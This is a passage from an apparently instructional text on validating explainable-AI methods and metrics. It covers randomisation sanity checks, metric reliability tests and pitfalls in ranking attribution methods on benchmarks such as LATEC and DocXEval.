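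In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of images in these tests. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only object in the image, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and similar maps are then not evidence about the method. They built tasks where the correct explanation differs from what merely stands out. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. The fine-tuned network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both halves of the image for a random one.

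These results are mostly example images, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, however, its maps still fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* likewise attributes such failures to the combination of method, network and task. Yona and Greenfeld add that both methods pass once the task is well chosen, so the test may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

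These objections have led to proposed revisions, such as keeping the signs of the attribution values. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing the maps only where the network responds to the input, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that such changes depend on the network's architecture, which makes the test less general.

Researchers still use the original procedure and sometimes overinterpret the results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own model's layers, found low similarity between the maps, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and random numbers would also have produced it.

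### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had used the standard analysis of the time, running thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Researchers have obtained plausible heat maps, readable sparse-autoencoder features and circuits from networks with random weights.

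The paper also includes a small demonstration using BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. The demonstration runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looks for directions in the network's activity that correlate with whether a review is positive. Many pass the usual 5% significance threshold, which is unsurprising because 600 such comparisons on pure noise would produce about 30 passes. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove them.

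In the paper's other result, a simple classifier (a "probe") trained on the random network's activity predicts the sentiment of new reviews better than chance. No correction removes this result, because the activity does contain information about sentiment. Even a random network turns different words into different activity, so the probe can learn which activity goes with "superb". The probe's success therefore doesn't show that BERT itself had computed the sentiment.

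Testers can address this problem by repeating the analysis on random networks and comparing the results. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained network, and the tester repeats the analysis on 20 randomised copies. If none reaches 80%, the chance of the trained network scoring highest if it were no different from the random copies is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the copies average 74%, most of the apparent success comes from the words and the probe. The paper reports that, for probes, a test of this kind eliminates some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

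Full randomisation is an easy test to pass, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder controls. The tester can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at one layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the network. A partly trained copy can show whether a finding was already present early in training. Several of these controls need at most one extra run of the model.

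The larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The researcher then reports how large the remaining error is, how much the explanation varies between samples and random seeds, and whether another explanation fits equally well. In the earlier "or" model with both inputs at 1, "x1 alone is enough" and "x2 alone is enough" are equally correct, and better statistics would not give a reason to prefer either, so a method should return both.

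The paper calls this lack of a unique answer the common cause of the field's false findings, but its demonstration doesn't support so broad a claim. It classifies the BERT example as a combination of sampling error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed, and neither requires two explanations to fit equally well. The recommendation to run random controls doesn't depend on this theory. The paper exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

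### Is the metric consistent?

Metrics need controls as much as explanation methods do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) adapted controls from psychological testing, where researchers check that a test gives consistent results before asking whether it measures the right thing. They trained one network on small photographs and scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. They checked whether the methods ranked in the same order across images, whether the scores of different methods rose and fell together from image to image, and whether different metrics agreed.

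For the first check they used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, below the common reliability threshold of 0.65, so disagreement was still 52% of what chance would produce. Without the edge detector, which ranked in much the same place for most images, the highest value was 0.37.

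The ranking of methods also depended on the test's settings. When the test removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input ranked highest if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP ranked highest if random colours did. When the test removed the least important pixels first, the order of the methods reversed and the edge detector did best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that maps resembling edge detection give low importance to large patches of plain colour, and that replacing those patches with an average removes little that the network needs.

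A low alpha does not prove that a metric is bad. One method may be better on frogs and another on ships, and a perfect metric would then rank them differently on different images. An average over 10,000 images can also be stable when the scores for single images are not. A low alpha is therefore a stronger warning for someone scoring the explanation of a single decision, as a doctor or loan officer would. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, and they present their findings as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, with the tests to be repeated on the user's own model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of their checks and repeats the caution that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid.

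### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned the idea into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. Their starting point is that a metric applied to an unverifiable explanation gives an unverifiable score. The input and the network, however, can be changed by a controlled amount, because the effect on the prediction is visible. The procedure has three steps:

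1. State the ways in which a metric could fail.
2. Change the input or the network's weights, in some runs slightly and in others severely.
3. Compare the metric's results before and after each change.

A good metric should give nearly the same results after a minor change, one that leaves the predicted class as it was, and clearly different results after a disruptive change. A metric that fails the first requirement is sensitive to noise, and one that fails the second would give much the same score whatever the network was doing.

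A metric can meet both requirements for the wrong reason. For example, one that ignored the explanation and returned the network's confidence would stay steady under small changes and react to large ones. Comparing several explanation methods would expose this flaw, because the metric would give them all the same score. MetaQuantus can therefore find faults in a metric but cannot establish that it measures faithfulness, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. Of the ten metrics they tested, Pixel Flipping, a form of deletion test, performed best, though not perfectly.

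### A decision tree as the answer key

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) wanted to test four metrics without assuming what properties a good metric has. They gave the metrics explanations that should be perfect because they came from a decision tree's own rules. They used two datasets of synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured ones. Each dataset had 50,000 images for training the tree and 2,000 for the test. The first three metrics in the table should reach 1 by the team's standard, and infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in output, should be 0.

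| Metric | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best metric was 30% away from the expected value, but in the results, the best score is 21% short on black backgrounds and 51% short on textured ones. The team concludes that existing metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

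That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tree's explanations were perfect. They listed every pixel on the path to the decision and weighted each one by how well its split had sorted the training data, not by its effect on the output. Suppose a tree outputs 5 if pixel 1 is black. If pixel 1 is white, it outputs 5 when pixel 2 is white and 1 when pixel 2 is black. For an image with both pixels white, changing only pixel 1 to black leaves the output at 5, while changing only pixel 2 lowers it to 1. The explanation lists both pixels because both are on the path, so a removal metric can correctly give it less than a perfect score.

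The second assumption, that a perfect explanation scores 1, fails for region perturbation. This method averages the fall in output as parts of the image are removed, starting from a fall of 0. For the earlier model 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, the correct order gives falls of 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.625, the highest score any order can reach. We therefore cannot tell whether a score of 0.219 means low fidelity without knowing the best attainable score.

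The comparison between backgrounds is more informative. Black patches blend into a black background but not into a texture, and three of the four metrics got much worse on the textured images. Region perturbation rose slightly, although the paper says all four got worse. The results support the worry that unnatural inputs affect removal metrics, but they do not show how large the resulting errors in scoring explanations are.

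### Rebuilding the predictions

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) proposes a new metric and tests it and five others on damaged explanations. The metric is based on the idea that an explanation of how a model uses its inputs should be enough to reconstruct the model's predictions.

They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values. Partial dependence plots (PDP) already have this form. They show the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value and the others keep the values they have in the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) are similar curves built from small steps within the data. For SHAP and LIME, which explain single predictions, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions of cases with similar feature values. To predict a new case, they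 read off each feature's effect, add the effects together and add a constant. They fit nothing else, so a clever learner cannot make up for a poor explanation. The score is

fit = 1 − squared error of the rebuilt predictions / squared error of always guessing the average

Suppose a model is 2a + b, where a and b are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output is 1.5. The curve for a is −1 at 0 and +1 at 1, and the curve for b is −0.5 at 0 and +0.5 at 1. For a = 1 and b = 0, the rebuilt prediction is 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2, which is correct, and the fit over all cases is 1. Swapping the two values on each curve leaves the sizes of the effects the same but changes the rebuilt prediction for that case to 1. Every error is then twice the difference between the model's output and its average, so the fit falls to 1 − 4 = −3.

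They did the same with real explanations, shuffling the values along each curve. These are averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model:

| Method | Fit of intact explanation | Fit after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The metric therefore depends on the content of the explanation. LIME's score fell less because its curves are flatter, and a flat wrong curve lowers the score less than a steep one, so the smaller fall does not show that LIME is more robust. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed the curves to be rescaled, LIME's fit rose to 0.762.

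In a second control, Selbæk and Hammer used no explanation and applied the averaging step directly to the model's own predictions, allowing the same rescaling. This control averaged 0.781, against 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. Its average was higher than LIME's 0.762, and its gap to ALE was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although Selbæk and Hammer say that it scored below every explanation method. The PDP and SHAP curves add something beyond the predictions, but much less than the fall after shuffling might suggest.

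They also warn against a shortcut for SHAP that predicts a new case by averaging the total attributions of nearby cases. A case's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so the result doesn't depend on how SHAP divides that total among the features. Invented attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

### Six metrics on damaged explanations

To test the metrics, Selbæk and Hammer made increasingly bad explanations. They added noise to the curves at 0.5, 1 and 2 times each curve's spread, and finally shuffled them. A working metric should rate the intact explanation above every damaged one. The table shows how often each metric did so, where 50% is chance.

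| Metric | Slight noise (0.5) | Heavy noise (2) | Shuffled | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

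Infidelity worked under heavy noise but usually scored the shuffled explanation as better than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its reliance on attribution sizes, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity gave the wrong result about two thirds of the time. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance on a few features, and noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features at random. If damage turns attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, both scores improve. They can still describe how easy an explanation is to read, but a benchmark that counts them towards correctness will give better scores to explanations with errors like these.

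Their own metric did not beat faithfulness correlation (the difference was not significant, p = 0.37). They report this openly, which makes their negative findings about other metrics easier to believe. They also point out that the ladder damages the curves that some of the metrics, including theirs, use.

Max-sensitivity's high score depends on the kind of damage. The metric measures how far an explanation moves when the input changes slightly, and noise makes curves jagged, so it easily detects this damage. Multiplying every attribution by −1 would make the explanation wrong about the direction of every effect but leave max-sensitivity unchanged. A ladder should therefore include reversed signs and attributions swapped between features as well as noise.

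Faithfulness correlation, the best metric here, fell to 0.298 on the decision tree's textured images. The two results are compatible because a metric can rank explanations correctly even if its values mean nothing on their own. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked whether a supposedly perfect explanation gets a perfect score, while Selbæk and Hammer checked whether an intact explanation scores better than a damaged version of itself. The data also differed, with images of thousands of pixels in one study and tables of at most 57 columns in the other.

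### What rebuilt predictions cannot show

Adding up one curve per feature loses the features' joint effects. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, x1 and x2, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1 and SHAP correctly gives each input 0.5. When x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, the output is −1 and each input gets −0.5. The average effect of x1 when x1 = 1 is therefore 0, and so is every other point on both curves. The fit is 0, the same as with no explanation, although SHAP described every prediction correctly.

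Selbæk and Hammer estimate the largest share of a model's variation that a sum of single-feature curves could capture. A fit of 0.5 is excellent if this limit is 0.5 but poor if it is 1. They prove that partial dependence plot (PDP) curves reach the limit when features are independent.

The limit does not hold when features depend on each other, as they usually do. On the real datasets, 48% of the results for methods other than PDP were above it. Computing a PDP curve requires running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight, and the curve is distorted if the model behaves oddly there. The ranking of SHAP and PDP also changes with dependence. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096. Selbæk and Hammer had removed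 one further dataset because PDP failed so badly on it with one model that the result dominated the averages, and they acknowledge that this discarded evidence for their own point.

Rescaling the curves is an easy check for dependent features. If it improves the fit on new data, the features are probably dependent. With independent features, the gain was close to zero for three of the four kinds of model and slightly negative for the fourth. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranged from 4% to 59%, so the gain can reveal dependence but can't measure how strong it is.

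An explanation can fit a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong when features duplicate each other. If a always equals b, an explanation of the earlier model 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c also reproduces the outputs of 0.9a + 0.1c perfectly, although the second model ignores b.

### Which control to run first

The cheapest controls catch the crudest faults, so it makes sense to start with them and fix each failure before going on.

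1. **Run the method on a model with an obvious answer.** Selbæk and Hammer found that a widely used LIME package stores a second copy of its coefficients with the signs reversed, and that reading the more obvious entry in regression turns every explanation upside down. They now guard against this with a model whose output is known to rise with one feature. A failure here usually means a fault in the code or settings and says nothing about the method's theory.
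2. **Damage explanations and score them with the metric.** A metric that rates shuffled, noisy or sign-reversed explanations above intact ones should not count as evidence of faithfulness. Edge detectors and random maps belong in this step too, as in XAI-TRIS. If they score well, the metric may be rewarding the shape of a map.
3. **Change the metric's settings and the sample of inputs.** If the order of the methods changes, the ranking holds only for the settings used. If the order is steady on average but not for single inputs, the metric can compare methods but should not be used to judge individual explanations.
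4. **Randomise the model's weights.** The tester should first check that the outputs changed, and compare explanations with their signs. If the outputs changed and the explanation did not, the method is unsuitable for that model and task. A second task with several objects per image can show whether the fault is more general.
5. **Repeat the whole analysis on about 20 random models.** If they yield findings as strong as the real one, the finding does not depend on what the model learned. It may still be a true statement about the data or the architecture.

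Each of these conditions is necessary, but a method can meet some of them perfectly and still explain nothing. For example, a program could use the network's weights and the input to seed a random-number generator. It would return the same map every time for the same network and picture, and a completely different one after any change to the weights, so it would get the best possible score on the weight test.

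## From scores to a ranking of methods

A metric that passes its control tests still produces only scores, often thousands of them. To claim that one method is best, researchers have to combine scores from different inputs, datasets, models and metrics, and how they combine them can determine which method ranks first.

Suppose two methods get these scores on three datasets, where higher is better:

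| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.633 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.567 | 1.33 |

A has the higher mean score because of its large lead on dataset 1, but B has the better mean rank because it wins on the other two datasets. The mean score is the right summary only if a lead of 0.30 on dataset 1 is worth six leads of 0.05 elsewhere, which depends on the scale of the scores. If scores on dataset 1 were ten times smaller, A would score 0.09 and B 0.06 on it, and B would have the higher mean, 0.387 against 0.363.

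Ranks don't depend on the scale, but they do depend on which other methods are included. Suppose we add methods C and D, which score 0.80 and 0.70 on dataset 1 and below 0.50 on the others. B drops to fourth on dataset 1, and its mean rank becomes (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2.00. A stays at 1.67 and now leads, although the scores of A and B haven't changed.

A statistical test estimates how likely such a result would be by chance. If A and B were equally good, one of them would always win at least two of the three datasets, so B's two wins are no evidence that it is better. One method would win all three 25% of the time. With more methods, researchers often use a Friedman test to check whether any of them differ, and then compare them in pairs. A critical-difference diagram places the methods along a line by mean rank and uses a bar to join those that the tests do not find a significant difference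 between. A bar would join A and B, but with only three datasets this would not prove that they are equally good.

Readers learn more from the three separate results than from either average. Someone whose data resemble dataset 1, for example, should probably choose A. Reporting metrics separately is also more informative, because readers can't tell from a single average of faithfulness and stability which of the two a method is good at.

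### Toolkits and large comparisons

Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus, an open-source toolkit of evaluation metrics, for computing scores reproducibly. Shared code removes accidental differences between implementations, but users still choose the settings and how to combine the scores. The M4 benchmark compares the faithfulness of attribution methods across several metrics, input types and models.

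Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced a larger comparison, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They had looked at 18 earlier studies and found contradictory conclusions about some methods, including Grad-CAM. LATEC covers 17 methods and three types of input: ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Each type has three datasets and three model architectures. Some methods do not work on every model, which leaves 378 combinations of method, dataset and model. Scoring these with 20 metrics on 50 inputs each gives 378,000 scores.

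Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure stability under small changes, and three measure how simple an explanation is. For each metric, Klein and colleagues take the median score on every dataset and model, average these medians and rank the methods. They then report each method's mean rank within a group of metrics, along with the standard deviation of its ranks.

The standard deviation is useful because a mean rank can hide extreme disagreement between metrics. On images, LRP attention, which filters a transformer's attention weights by relevance, came first on three faithfulness metrics, 16th on two and last on another. Its mean rank of about 7.5 is far from any of these results. The metric that ranked it last checks whether inputs with similar heat maps get the same prediction. Klein and colleagues admit that this hardly works on ImageNet, where a sample of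 50 pictures from 1,000 classes will rarely contain several with the same label.

### Why metrics rank the same method differently

For four of the methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the metrics in a group agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases on images. Klein and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over faithfulness to the circularity discussed earlier, where a method works like the metric. Occlusion hides whole regions of a picture. It came third on region perturbation, which also replaces whole regions, but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which remove small batches of pixels. Occlusion assigns importance to a whole region at a time, so its scores give little information about the order of pixels within that region.

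Metrics can also resemble one another. Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping produced similar rankings, while ROAD, designed to correct a fault in such tests, tended to rank methods in the opposite order. Klein and colleagues recommend using many different metrics, but averaging the ranks gives extra weight to groups of similar metrics. If a method ranks second on three similar metrics and 14th on a different one, its mean rank is 5. With only one of the similar metrics included, it would be 8. If the fault ROAD was designed to correct is real, agreement among three metrics that share it should not outweigh ROAD's result.

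Agreement between metrics also doesn't show that they are right. The three simplicity metrics almost always agreed, and they rated Grad-CAM's smooth heat maps as more complex than many speckled ones. They treat every pixel separately, so one large blob counts as more complex than a few scattered dots. Klein and colleagues consider this counterintuitive and advise caution with these results.

They also adjusted a metric's settings if its scores barely distinguished the methods. Doing this before ranking anything prevented them from favouring a particular winner. However, some methods may be equally faithful, and adjusting a metric until it separates them makes that harder to discover.

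LATEC's main recommendation is Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many replacement values. Klein and colleagues describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. But its mean ranks on point clouds were about average, at 8.0 and 7.5 out of 14. On images, it ranked last on all three simplicity metrics.

### DocXEval

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. It covers eight datasets and three tasks: classifying documents, labelling individual words (for example, as a price) and answering questions. Two of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa, use only the text and its order. LiLT also uses the layout, and LayoutLMv3 also uses both the layout and the page image.

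Five faithfulness metrics produced strongly correlated rankings. Another, sensitivity-n, correlated with other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the others, and Saifullah and colleagues call both unsuitable for this setting. Monotonicity gives only 0 or 1, and was nearly always 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention. With so little variation, neither metric could have correlated with the others, so this result does not show that they would fail on different data or with different settings.

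The table lists the leading methods in the paper's order. The "mathematical properties" include whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Feature ablation removes one word or image patch at a time, while occlusion removes a sliding window of them. Raw attention uses a model's attention weights directly, and attention rollout combines them across layers.

| Criterion | Leading methods |
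|---|---|
| Mathematical properties | LIME, integrated gradients, raw attention, occlusion |
| Faithfulness | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |
| Simplicity | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
| Stability | Attention rollout, raw attention, integrated gradients, occlusion |

Saifullah and colleagues name occlusion the best method overall. But if their lists of methods are in rank order, raw attention ranks above occlusion on three of the four criteria and would come first if the criteria were averaged. They prefer occlusion partly because attention weights cover only some of the inputs and because of how the explanations looked in examples. These reasons are sensible, but they make the choice of overall winner depend on judgement as well as scores.

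Apart from any advantage in accuracy, occlusion probably also leads on faithfulness because it used the same replacement values as most of the faithfulness metrics. It had therefore already measured something close to what those metrics test.

### Counting one dataset four times

DocXEval ranks the methods once for each combination of eight datasets and four models, which makes 32 rankings. The rankings are not independent, because all four models read the same documents. Suppose method A beats method B on six of the eight datasets, and all four models agree every time. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided across eight datasets would occur about 29% of the time. Treating the result as 24 wins in 32 independent comparisons would lower that probability to about 0.7%. The right figure is somewhere in between, since the models do differ.

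Whether scores are averaged over the models before testing has a large effect on DocXEval's significance tests. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, so Saifullah and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons with Holm's method, which finds no significant differences unless the smallest p-value is below 0.05 / 78, or about 0.0006. If they had averaged over the models first, each method would have had only eight scores, one for each dataset. The lowest p-value their pairwise test can give with eight scores per method is 2 / 2⁸, or about 0.008, so no two methods could have differed significantly, however consistent the results were.

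Repeated runs with different random seeds are even less independent. If two methods are equally good, there is a 25% chance that one of them wins on all three of three datasets. If researchers run each comparison five times and count 15 wins out of 15, that probability appears to fall to 0.006%. They can avoid this by averaging the runs on each dataset before comparing methods across datasets. The spread between runs is still worth reporting, because it shows how much a single run can be trusted.

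### Choices that move a method up or down

**Model architecture.** Most methods in LATEC ranked similarly across architectures, but Grad-CAM and its relatives were exceptions. On image faithfulness, Grad-CAM++ came fourth of 14 methods on convolutional networks and 14th of 17 on transformers. The transformer ranking includes three extra attention-based methods, but even without them Grad-CAM++ would have been 11th. LRP's rank for stability on images also fell sharply, perhaps partly because Klein and colleagues had to use a different version of LRP on transformers.

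**Method settings.** LATEC ran LIME and KernelSHAP with only ten altered copies of each input. An ImageNet picture had 196 patches, so ten copies provided very little information about each patch. DocXEval used 200 copies. LIME had the worst mean rank for faithfulness on LATEC's images but the best on its point clouds, also with ten copies. The small number of copies may have contributed to the poor rank on images, but it can't be the whole explanation, and Klein and colleagues used a different kind of regression on point clouds. They tested the effect of different settings for only three high-ranking methods. Sarpong and Commey advise comparing each approximation with a run that uses more computation before concluding that two methods disagree.

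When some attributions are negative, a removal test can give the same correct explanation a good or poor score depending on whether the tester ranks inputs by signed value or absolute size. Suppose a model is 0.5a − 0.4b + 0.1c, every input is 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The output is 0.2, and the correct attributions are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. The top two inputs by signed value are a and c, and removing them lowers the output by 0.6. If the tester ranks by absolute size instead, the top two are a and b, and removing them lowers the output by only 0.1.

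LATEC sets negative attributions to zero because some of the methods it compares cannot produce them. This allows all the methods to be compared on the same basis, but they get no credit for finding evidence against a prediction. A method that wrongly gave a feature an attribution of 0 would get the same score as one that correctly gave it a negative attribution.

**Selection of inputs.** LATEC scores methods on 50 inputs per dataset, and DocXEval on between 50 and 1,000. If the gap between two methods' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across inputs, the average gap has a margin of error of about 0.08 with 50 inputs and about 0.02 with 1,000. Many benchmarks with planted features use only inputs that the model classified correctly, so their rankings may not apply to a user who wants to understand the model's mistakes.

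### Does the score measure faithfulness?

A precise, statistically sound ranking can still compare methods on the wrong property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Of the 445 language model benchmarks it reviewed, 53.4% gave evidence of validity and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Benchmarks of explanations have the same difficulty, because an explanation's faithfulness, like a language model's reasoning ability, usually has to be inferred from indirect measures.

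*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scored well at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays by recognising the chest drains used to treat them. Similarly, an edge detector can score well on XAI-TRIS without using the model being explained.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that would also work for explanations. Measures of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of other qualities (discriminant validity).

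DocXEval's five correlated metrics seem to pass the check for agreement, but they all change the model's input using the same replacement values, so they may agree because they share errors. A removal test and a test with a known answer ranking methods in the same order would be stronger evidence. On the hand-made image classifier described earlier, these two tests ranked RISE and integrated gradients in opposite orders.

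Benchmark authors could check discriminant validity by scoring two kinds of random heat map, one speckled and one with large smooth patches. Neither contains any information about the model, so their scores on a faithfulness metric should be about equal. If one kind consistently scores higher, the metric partly measures the map's spatial pattern.

### Does a high rank predict usefulness?

People who choose a method from a leaderboard usually want to use it on a different model. LATEC partly supports this, because ranks were similar across datasets of the same type and, for most methods, across architectures. But LIME ranked worst on images and best on point clouds, so ranks may not carry over to a new type of input. As described earlier, synthetic benchmarks also differ on which method is best, even when they all use images.

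A stable rank does not show that a method helps anyone. The evidence on whether better scores mean more useful methods is limited and mostly discouraging. In Colin and colleagues' study, deletion scores were a poor predictor of which explanations helped participants. In AuditBench, the investigating agent failed to use good evidence that some of the tools produced. Sarpong and Commey write that tests with experts doing real tasks remain rare, and that it is an open question whether methods with the right mathematical properties are more useful in practice.

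A direct test would rank methods on a benchmark, rank them again by how much their explanations help people working with a model the benchmark did not include, and compare the two rankings. It would need a fair number of methods, because with six, as in each of Colin and colleagues' comparisons, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and with ten about 0.65. Until more such studies exist, it is safer to use a ranking to choose two or three methods to test on the model and task in question.

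### What to report and what to ask

Benchmark authors should report:

- **Every dataset, model and metric separately, as well as any average.** A and B change places depending on the summary.
- **The number of independent datasets.** Six wins out of eight can look conclusive if each dataset counts four times.
- **All settings, and the data used to choose them.** LATEC ran LIME with ten altered copies, and the makers of CLEVR-XAI tuned methods on the benchmark itself.
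- **The treatment of negative attributions.** This alone changed the fall in output from 0.6 to 0.1 in the example above.
- **Scores for random maps and edge detectors.** On XAI-TRIS, these sometimes beat real methods.
- **Control tests of each metric, such as MetaQuantus or damaged explanations.** Infidelity usually preferred shuffled explanations to intact ones.
- **Code and individual scores.** Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts to replicate the results. LATEC's makers released all their heat maps and scores, so others can combine them differently.

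People choosing a method should ask:

- **Does the reference or metric match my question?** OpenXAI's comparison with coefficients favours methods that describe small changes, which is little help to someone who wants to know what each input contributed.
- **Did the benchmark use my type of data and model?** Grad-CAM++ did well on convolutional networks and badly on transformers.
- **Does the winner work like the metric?** Occlusion came third on a test that replaces regions and 16th on one that changes small batches of pixels.
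- **Does its lead hold on a metric it was not trained on?** AHA's lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012 on ROAD.
- **Has anyone tested it with people doing a task like mine?** Heat maps helped people predict the husky classifier but not the fox classifier.
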